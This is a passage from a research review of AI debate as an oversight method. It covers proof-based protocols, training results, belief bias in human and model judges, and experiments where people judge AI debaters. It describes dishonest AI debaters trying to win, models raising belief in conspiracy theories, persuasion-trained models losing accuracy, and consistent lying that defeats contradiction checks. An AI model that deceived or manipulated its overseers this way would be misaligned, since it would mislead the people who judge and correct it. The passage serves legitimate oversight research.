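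Their example is an AI system that has written a social science paper and has to defend one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice reports that 66 of them are sound and support it. If the assumption fails this standard, at most 49 papers are sound and support it, so at least 17 of her 66 reports are wrong. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he will find a wrong report more than a quarter of the time.

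If Alice reports only 50 supporting papers, a single wrong report may decide the outcome. Checking one paper at random would then find the error one time in 50, and Bob might have to read all 50 to be sure of finding it.

| Papers Alice reports as supporting, out of 99 | Fewest wrong reports if her claim is false | Chance that one check finds a wrong report | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
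| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, which Li and colleagues use to decide whether a split is too sensitive. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims for which reversing all of Alice's answers to them would reverse her conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. With 66 supporting papers, each of them gets a weight of 1/17, so the total is 66/17, or about 3.9. At the correct answers, the fractional block sensitivity equals the smallest *ρ* for which the split is *ρ*-stable.

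Bob can also use the weights to decide what to check. Suppose Alice argues that a bridge is safe because the load calculation is right and at least two of three inspections were sound. She says that all four sub-claims are true. An error in the calculation would overturn her conclusion, so the calculation gets a weight of 1. It would take two unsound inspections to overturn it, so each inspection gets ½. The weights total 2.5, so Bob should check the calculation 40% of the time and each inspection 20% of the time. If Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false sub-claim, whichever ones are false.

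The restriction can also hurt an honest Alice. If exactly 50 papers support the assumption and the limit is 4, she loses unless she can find a better argument. Li and colleagues defend this, saying people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and fails if one of them changes.

### Longer debates

The claim that a paper is sound may also be too hard to judge directly, so Alice may have to split it too. Suppose she splits claims on three levels, each into 99 parts, with a fractional block sensitivity of at most 4 each time. The bottom level then has 99³ = 970,299 claims. If her original answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1-in-4 chance of picking a false claim at each level, and so at least a 1-in-64 (4³) chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom.

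In a single debate, a dishonest Alice may therefore still win 63 times out of 64. But an honest Alice who can find suitable splits never loses, so Bob can repeat the debate until he catches a lie. About 190 repetitions give him a 95% chance of catching one. Repeating the debate works only if the judge is reliable. If the judge wrongly ruled against Alice in 1% of debates, she would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 190 even if she were always honest.

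The number of repetitions also grows quickly with depth. At ten levels, 4¹⁰ is more than a million. And the protocol saves no work when every sub-claim has to be true. If Alice splits a column of 1,024 invoices in half ten times, each split has a sensitivity of 2, and 2¹⁰ equals the number of invoices. Mathematical proofs have the same structure. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters might have to prove mathematical claims in a language that a computer can check, and use debate only for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

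Where the protocol works, its guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they apply to each question separately instead of on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the best probabilities for Bob to give depend on how Alice plays.

### Why no protocol can do much better with the same assumptions

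Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how many questions a checker must ask. Suppose every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least *ρ*, the argument has *d* levels, and the checker asks at most *m* of the bottom-level questions. Then changing some set of bottom-level answers would reverse the conclusion, and the checker has at most an *m*/*ρ*^*d* chance of asking about any of them. The rest of the time, the checker gets the same answers whether the conclusion is true or false. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, a checker who wants to be right at least 90% of the time in both cases needs to ask at least 52 questions.

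This count includes the questions Bob considers when he predicts what the judge would say. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge answers only one question, but Bob may have to work through all 970,299 to find the one to dispute. The bound also assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, because otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

More importantly, it treats human judgement as a black box, like the oracle in doubly-efficient debate, so the debaters cannot use knowledge of how people reach their answers. In practice, someone who rejects one study for lacking a control group will probably reject others for the same reason, and a debater who knew this would not have to check each study separately.

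*How to Avoid Debate* cites a similar limit, proved by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, on methods with a single prover. The limit applies to results that one wrong answer could overturn. The paper suggests making such results less fragile by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with random mistakes, but not if everyone makes the same mistake.

To get past the lower bound, researchers would have to use some structure in human judgement or find another way to use what Bob knows. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could describe human judgement precisely enough to apply the strongest single-prover results, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

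### A first attempt at training

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long reading passages. Alice and Bob started as copies of the same model, with one billion parameters in the main experiment and three or eight billion in others. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. The researchers trained Bob after each batch of debates to give more accurate probabilities, and they updated Alice after every fifth batch.

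Neither debater learned much. In the main experiment, Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Alice's behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a sample debate between trained three-billion-parameter models, Alice's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob gave them probabilities near 50% even though he could read the passage.

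Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and argue that model size alone does not explain it. Their experiment does not establish this, because the models were very small by 2026 standards, the debates were shallow, and the judge's answers were noisy. Because Alice barely changed, we also learn little about what she would do if training worked. Guan and Hou say they have not refuted the protocol, and they did not test it on arguments with hidden flaws.

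Li and colleagues report no experiments. Their protocol might make training easier, because Bob can calculate his strategy from the structure of Alice's argument instead of learning it. But Alice would still have to learn to split claims into relevant sub-claims, which the models in Guan and Hou's experiment often failed to do.

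## How prior belief affects people's judgement of arguments

Belief bias means judging an argument by its conclusion instead of its reasoning. It favours whichever debater defends the answer the judge already finds plausible, and it will favour the same side again in a second debate before a judge with similar beliefs.

### Two arguments about cigarettes

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, built problems on arguments like these two, which share their premises:

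- No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.
- No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The first argument is valid, but few people believe its conclusion. If nothing addictive is cheap, then cheap cigarettes cannot be addictive. The second argument's conclusion is obviously true but does not follow from its premises. The premises could be true even if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world.

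The students read such arguments, usually inside a short passage written like a news article, and said whether the conclusion followed, assuming the passage was true. The table gives the percentage who said the conclusion followed.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
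| 2 | 64 | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 | 32 | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. The second produced the same pattern when students saw the premises without the surrounding passage. In the third, the instructions stressed twice that students should say "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically from the passage. Two thirds still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so misunderstanding of the task is unlikely to explain much of the effect.

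Whether an argument was valid also affected students' judgements, mainly when the conclusion was hard to believe. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the reasoning only when they disagree. Alternatively, people may examine every argument but misunderstand what "follows" means. Some students may have thought the second conclusion followed because the premises about cigarettes do not contradict it.

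### Worse reasoning or a lower bar

Both explanations imply that people are worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued instead that believable conclusions only make people more willing to call any argument valid, and that the usual way of analysing the data had made this look like a difference in ability.

Suppose every argument strikes a person as having a certain strength, and the person accepts those that clear a bar. Valid arguments score one point higher than invalid ones on average, and the scores in each group have a standard deviation of one point. With a low bar for believable conclusions, the person might accept 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones, a gap of 24 percentage points. With a higher bar for unbelievable conclusions, the same person might accept 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 points. The change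 in the bar alone widens the gap and makes the person seem to reason better about unbelievable conclusions.

Klauer and Kellen replied that answers to a plain valid-or-invalid question better fit an older model in which people either detect whether an argument is valid or guess. They concluded that belief bias is more than a shift in how readily people call an argument valid. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, concluded that it is only such a shift.

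Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants, who had rated how sure they were of each answer. On average, people told valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not they believed the conclusions. This supports the claim that the bar moves. But the average concealed a difference between two kinds of people in the one large study that had also given participants three trick questions, such as how long five workers need to make five widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. (The answer is 100 days.)

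The 111 people who got at least one of the three trick questions right judged arguments better when they disbelieved the conclusion. If they had leaned towards neither answer, they would have been right about 75% of the time for unbelievable conclusions and 68% for believable ones. For the 71 who got all three questions wrong, the figures were 60% and 61%. Careful thinkers therefore seem to take more care over conclusions they doubt, so a debate's organisers cannot expect to remove belief bias by choosing cleverer judges.

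Comparing arguments directly may reduce belief bias. Trippas, Verde and Handley, in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, showed people two syllogisms side by side, asked which was valid, and found no belief bias. When people could see only one set of premises at a time, belief did have an effect, and they did better with unbelievable conclusions. A judged debate also puts two cases side by side, but their conclusions contradict each other. A judge who finds one conclusion believable will usually doubt the other, so accepting weaker arguments for believable conclusions still gives one side an advantage.

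### People who care about the answer

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) studied how people judge evidence on a question they feel strongly about, whether the death penalty deters murder. They selected 48 Stanford students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against, and gave each of them two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it does not.

On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that favoured deterrence as 3.1 points better conducted than the other, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. After reading both studies in full, supporters reported becoming more supportive and opponents more opposed. When the students had seen only a study's result, both groups reported moving in the direction of that result. Their reported opinions moved apart only after they read about the methods, along with criticisms and rebuttals, which gave them material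 they could use to dismiss the study they disliked.

Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker as a result. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found the same with real campaign material on gun control and affirmative action, although they repeatedly told their 262 students to be fair. Students who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly spent four to seven seconds longer on arguments they disagreed with, an increase of 25–50%. The thoughts students listed about such arguments were almost all hostile.

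The students could also choose eight arguments to read from sixteen, each labelled with its source. The most knowledgeable third chose sources on their own side 70–75% of the time. The judge of a debate can't select arguments this way, because they have to hear both advocates, but they may still listen to one more critically than the other.

### Does contrary evidence push people further apart?

Taber and Lodge also measured opinions before and after the students read the arguments. Among the most knowledgeable students who rated arguments about affirmative action, opinions became about 27% more extreme. The least knowledgeable students mostly did not polarise. But every student read arguments, so the experiment cannot show whether the arguments caused the change. Some students might have become more extreme just from thinking about the subject for an hour.

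The 1979 experiment has the same weakness, and relied on students' own reports of how their opinions had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence occasionally turns moderate opinions into extreme ones. They distinguished this from a neutral person forming a moderate opinion, which earlier work had also counted as polarisation.

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) randomly assigned people to see different evidence so that they could compare the groups directly. Their three experiments covered gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. The gun control experiment used a representative sample of 2,122 Americans and began about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, when feelings about guns were strong.

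Of 24 estimated effects on supporters and opponents, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, although only 11 were statistically significant. For instance, videos arguing against a higher minimum wage lowered supporters' preferred minimum wage by about $1.70. In the death penalty experiment, both supporters and opponents ended up about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence if they read two studies finding deterrence than if they read two finding the opposite. Yet in the group that saw one study of each kind, as in 1979, people again reported that their opinions had moved apart, so they seem to have misjudged how the evidence affected them.

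These subjects may not have mattered enough to the participants to reproduce the older finding, so Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, asked people which political issue they cared about most and had the language model GPT-3 write each person arguments about that issue. Mixed arguments and polite counterarguments never made people's opinions more extreme, and in some experiments made them less extreme or less certain. Opinions did become more extreme when the model attacked a person's position with contempt.

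So people criticise unwelcome arguments more severely than welcome ones, but usually still move a little towards them. An honest advocate can therefore expect good evidence for an unpopular answer to have some effect, which is encouraging for debate. Organisers also have a reason to forbid insults, because a dishonest advocate might otherwise benefit from provoking an exchange of abuse in front of a judge who already leans the wrong way.

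### When a prior belief should count

Someone with good reason to think a bridge is safe should be suspicious of a report that it is about to collapse. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue on similar grounds that even polarisation is consistent with unbiased evaluation of the evidence.

A numerical example shows where reasonable suspicion becomes bias. Suppose half of all inspection firms are careful and reach the right verdict 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and are right only 50% of the time. Anna is 90% sure that a bridge is safe, and Ben is 90% sure that it is not. A firm that neither of them knows reports that the bridge is unsafe.

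By Bayes' rule, Anna should now put the chance that the firm is careful at 26%, because a careful firm would probably have agreed with her. Ben should put it at 62%. They read the same report and rightly disagree about its quality, much as supporters and opponents of the death penalty disagreed about the two studies. Different ratings alone therefore do not prove bias.

But an unfavourable report should still make both engineers less confident that the bridge is safe. Taking careful and careless firms together, an unsafe bridge gets an unfavourable report 70% of the time and a safe one 30% of the time. Anna's confidence should therefore fall from 90% to 79%, and Ben's from 10% to about 5%. If a second unknown firm then reports that the bridge is safe, the two reports cancel out and both engineers should return to their original confidence.

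Anna mistakenly counts her opinion twice if she uses it to decide that the unfavourable firm is probably careless, discounts the firm's report for that reason, and then combines the discounted report with the same opinion. If she treats both reports this way, rating each firm by her original opinion, the mixed evidence raises her confidence from 90% to 95%. Ben's confidence falls from 10% to 5% if he makes the same mistake. Double-counting also means that Anna needs six unfavourable reports from different firms before she thinks the bridge is probably unsafe, when three should be enough.

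Polarisation can also be reasonable if people know different things about how to read the evidence. Suppose a test shows that the bridge bends visibly under a lorry. If Anna has good reason to think its builders designed it to flex, the result may reassure her while it alarms Ben. An observer who saw only the test and the two reactions could not tell whether either person was biased.

Taber and Lodge have some sympathy for people who give heavy weight to their carefully considered opinions, especially when new information comes from political opponents. But they add that someone who always distorts new information to fit old opinions cannot respond rationally to the world. In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, Cruz, Hayes and colleagues question whether psychologists should contrast logic with belief, since probabilistic theories of reasoning can include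 both.

That objection has less force against the experiments on syllogisms, because the instructions told people to assume that the premises were true. Judges in a real debate don't have to assume this, so a judge who hears a valid argument for an incredible conclusion may reasonably infer that one of the premises is false. This also makes it harder for honest debaters to argue for surprising truths. A judge who starts out 90% sure of the wrong answer, and who weighs the evidence correctly, will come to favor the right answer only if the evidence is more than nine times as likely if the honest side is right as if it is wrong.

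### Arguing for one side and judging the other

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber interpreted one-sided reasoning more favourably. They proposed that reasoning evolved for persuading other people and evaluating their attempts to persuade us. On this view, people naturally look for arguments for their own side and leave others to find the weaknesses. This divides the work efficiently as long as someone on the other side is listening, but a person reasoning alone has nobody to raise objections.

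Their best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because only an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule.

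In an experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998), 9% of students working alone solved the task, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Discussion seems to have led some groups to a correct answer that no member had at the start. If each student has a 9% chance of solving the task alone, only about four groups in ten would include a student who could.

Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016) tested the claim that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Participants solved reasoning problems and explained their answers. Later the experimenters showed them one of their own explanations as if someone else had written it. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected their own explanation, and they were more likely to reject it if it defended a wrong answer.

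These results depend on the problems having answers that people can demonstrate. Anyone who sees why the 7 matters in the card task can explain it in a sentence, and the others can check the explanation. Nobody can demonstrate in this way which immigration policy is best. Even with syllogisms, discussion helps less than the card task suggests. Groups judge syllogisms better than individuals do overall, but they do no better on the invalid ones. If everyone in a group finds a conclusion believable, nobody may feel the need to object.

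People can judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own and still judge them unfairly. The students in Taber and Lodge's experiments were evaluating arguments written by others, and they were strict only with the half that opposed their views. Mercier and Sperber accept that people who already agree tend to make each other more extreme, as the simulated groups that exchange one-sided reasons do. Their claim about evolution is harder to test than their claims about behaviour, but the case for debate does not depend on it. A judged debate needs a listener who can recognise a good argument for an unwelcome answer, and the evidence that people can do this is strongest where the argument is short and easy to check.

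### Conversations with AI about entrenched beliefs

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether arguments can overcome prior belief, because believers have often heard the objections before. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated more than 99% of them true.

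In follow-up work, the same researchers concluded that participants changed their minds mainly because of the factual counterevidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that the conversations also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so special trust in machines does not explain the result. A 20% fall is large for a single short conversation, though most participants still believed the theory to some degree. The fall fits the finding that people move towards good evidence even when they dislike it.

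Such conversations do not necessarily favor the truth. In experiments reported in 2026, Costello and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o argued against the theory with some participants and for it with others. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. A corrective conversation undid the new beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories.

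That last result suggests that truth gains an advantage when somebody holds the speaker to the facts. In a debate, an opponent could do this by pointing out false claims, but these participants heard only one side, like the judge in a consultancy.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied what makes AI systems persuasive in politics. Almost 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models, covering 707 political issues, and the researchers assessed the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Training models for persuasion made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less. Filling the conversation with factual claims was most effective.

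The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This does not show that false claims persuade people better than true ones, because a model pushed to produce many facts may run out of accurate ones and start making mistakes, while its listeners are persuaded by the quantity. Whatever the reason, training that rewards only persuasion can lower accuracy even if nobody intends it to. Debate training also rewards persuasion, and relies on the opponent to ensure that inaccurate claims hurt a debater's chance of winning.

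### Belief bias in language models

Replacing human judges with language models would not automatically remove belief bias. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which models made human-like errors. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues found such errors on syllogisms and the Wason selection task, and Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models choosing among several conclusions preferred plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises. Later work extended the finding to other rules of inference. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did better when the logically correct answer matched intuition.

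*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found reasoning mechanisms inside language models that work regardless of content. But these mechanisms are entangled with what the models know about the world, so plausible content can still sway the answer. Researchers have tried to reduce this bias with better prompts, further training, and adjustments to the models' internal activity as they run.

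*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* uses a program called Prover9, rather than a language model, to decide whether a syllogism's conclusion follows from its premises. The system first translates each sentence into a logical formula. Prover9 uses only the logical form, so its answer is the same whether the formulas are about cigarettes or arbitrary letters. The system can still err if it mistranslates a sentence. It can also judge only arguments that people can put into formulas, whereas most debates depend on how likely the premises are.

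These tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may make few errors on arguments with two premises. But a model that judges syllogisms well may still misjudge a long argument about a disputed question, where it must rely on its knowledge to assess the premises. As with people, a model's prior beliefs are legitimate evidence in such cases, but they can mislead it when they are wrong.

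## Experiments with human judges of AI debates

In most experiments on belief bias, people evaluate arguments that nobody answers. In a judged debate, an opponent can attack an argument before the judge relies on it. Since 2022, several research groups have tested whether having an opponent makes human judges more accurate.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In the first experiments, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people answer hard reading-comprehension questions with the help of one or two turns of debate. The debates did not improve people's accuracy, according to Carro and colleagues.

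Michael and colleagues had more success a year later with longer debates about science-fiction stories. The stories averaged about 27,700 characters, and only the debaters, not the judge, could read them. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies.

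The debaters were people, mostly from New York University's debate team. When GPT-4 took their place, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues expect debate's advantage over consultancy to grow with more skilled debaters. In 46% of the judges' errors in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a better debater would have used. In 52% of the errors in human consultancies, the adviser had obscured the evidence, and a better adviser would obscure it more effectively.

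Akbir Khan and colleagues then got good results with language models as debaters, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judges in Khan's study reached 88% accuracy after debate.

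Because the judge cannot read the story, a debate is partly a search for evidence. Suppose the question is who took a key, and several passages together show that it was the gardener. Much of the honest debater's job is to find and quote those passages, and the dishonest debater cannot deny that they are in the story. In a consultancy, an adviser defending the wrong answer leaves them out. Part of debate's advantage therefore comes from including someone who wants the judge to see the passages, as in the economists' models of disclosure. The judge still has to interpret them, because Michael and colleagues kept only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context.

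Together, the debaters could quote at most 1.8% of an average story per round, so they would need about 55 rounds to show the judge the whole story. Judges lost points for extra rounds, so they had a reason to stop much earlier.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* argues that this design tests only part of the theory. A highly capable AI system would also reason better than its judge, and on many questions nobody can verify the evidence the way software can verify a quotation.

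### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. They recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them.

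| Judges | Procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, which uses a lone adviser. Among sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, small enough to be chance. Compared with their accuracy at the start, both groups gained about seven points from debate. The difference between the two procedures was much larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them less accurate.

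In the consultancies, true answers also seemed to have some advantage even when no one argued the other side. Advisers arguing for the right answer changed the minds of 75% of judges who had started out wrong, while advisers arguing for the wrong answer changed the minds of 51% of judges who had started out right. Accuracy still fell in these sessions because more judges had started out right than wrong.

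The experiment provides weaker evidence about overcoming false beliefs than its design suggests. Sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges at the start, so a person's general outlook on COVID-19 was a poor predictor of whether they would be right about a specific claim. The judge's confidence in the first answer seems to have mattered more. Debate corrected 62% of wrong answers given with low confidence, but only 33% of those given with high confidence.

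Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o play judges with the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. These simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew whom they were addressing, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a role.

### Overseers who expect the model to be right

Unlike the judges in a consultancy, people who check the work of a real AI system usually know that it is right more often than not, and may trust it too much. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this by telling people that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

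In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They could question a chatbot that had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. Half the participants first read arguments a model had written for both possible answers to each question, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

Copying the model's original answers would have scored 75%. Participants averaged 71%, with 73% for those who read both arguments and 69% for those who did not. The planned tests found no reliable benefit from the arguments. An unplanned analysis found that people who read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong and less swayed by it overall. Someone who started out 50% confident in the model's answer would typically have ended at about 74% after reading both arguments and about 83% without them.

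Whether such caution improves accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who rejects 10% of its right answers must catch more than 30% of its wrong ones to do better than copying the model's answers. If it is right 99% of the time, a judge who rejects just 1% of its right answers must catch more than 99% of its wrong ones. An oversight method can therefore catch most of an accurate model's errors and still lower overall accuracy.

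Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people got the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from what it told them, or both. Looking for contradictions would work less well against a model that lies consistently.

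In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. All of them saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and half also got a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. The group with the list scored 73% and the other 74%, again about as well as copying GPT-4's answers. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. The study shows that access to evidence may not be enough when people start from an answer they expect to be right, but it doesn't test debate, because nobody argued for the other answer.

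Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people alone. On factual questions, participants did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This suggests that many relied on their own knowledge where they had it and copied the model's answers on the rest. This strategy helps less as models learn more of what people know.

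### Debate without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues removed the hidden text and chose scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other debater, who had not seen that argument, wrote in the same round: "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Judges had to decide which debater to believe without looking anything up.

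The human experiments had 507 participants in total, but the main comparison of debate with prior belief involves 92 of them.

| Procedure | Cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 72 panels of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
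| Debate, then vote weighted by confidence | 72 panels of three | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Among people who read a debate, 19 of the 54 who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer abandoned it. This makes it unlikely that their accuracy, which happened to start below 50%, rose only because they guessed again. In consultancy, people switched about equally often in both directions, as one would expect when the adviser is wrong half of the time, but their confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

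The judges' accuracy after debate is less impressive than the gain. They gave 53 right answers out of 92, only slightly better than coin tosses, which would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Those who began with a mistaken belief about the general topic improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose wrongly. The improvement on related claims was not statistically significant, though Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefits carry over to them. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

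Judges who were highly confident after the debate were right more often than average. Of all the judges who read debates on the claim they were judging, including those who later joined group discussions, 61% were right. Of the roughly 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or higher, 75% were right. A developer could use these high-confidence verdicts and send the remaining cases to more judges.

### AI judges in the same debates

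Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Three other large models changed little. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

The large models had probably learned most of the facts already, so debates gave them less new information than they gave people. The researchers therefore also instructed each model to hold either the right or the wrong belief about the general topic. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the right belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected the mistaken belief more often, but its accuracy still reached only 20%.

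Under these instructions, a model had to answer from the assigned point of view but revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its assigned belief may have been following the first instruction, so the experiment is weak evidence about how AI judges treat beliefs they acquired in training.

### Panels of judges

Human judges were most accurate when their votes were combined. Carro and colleagues assembled the voting panels afterwards by grouping people who had read the same debate but had not yet discussed it with anyone. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right verdict in 47 of the 72 panels, compared with 45 for a simple majority vote.

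Majority voting cancels out individual mistakes but strengthens shared ones. If three people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to 35%. In the experiment, simple voting gave the right verdict in 83% of panels where most members had the right general belief and in 42% of the other panels. A larger jury drawn from people with the same misconception could therefore be less accurate than a single judge.

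Group discussion did not improve people's accuracy. Among people who talked in groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, 63% were right before the discussion and 62% afterwards, although their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Panels of AI judges sometimes did worse after discussion. In panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring three judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. When single-model panels did not have to agree, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than mistaken ones (26% versus 18% in panels of three, and 17% versus 9% in panels of seven). The correct minority judges had reported higher confidence, so lower confidence does not explain why they gave in.

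Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be more persuasive among similar judges, or that models may stick more firmly to a mistaken belief they have been assigned. The difference was not statistically significant once they took confidence into account. In panels of different models given different personal backgrounds, mistaken minority judges yielded more often than correct ones, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. Because these panels varied both the models and the backgrounds, it is unclear which was responsible.

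### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

In all these experiments, the debaters were trying to persuade, but nobody deliberately gave one side a misleading style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side such a style in debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had often blamed. The 369 participants each read one debate, but not the story, and chose the suspect they thought was guilty.

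The researchers wrote one plain debate for each story, then rewrote the arguments and rebuttals of one side using one of four techniques:

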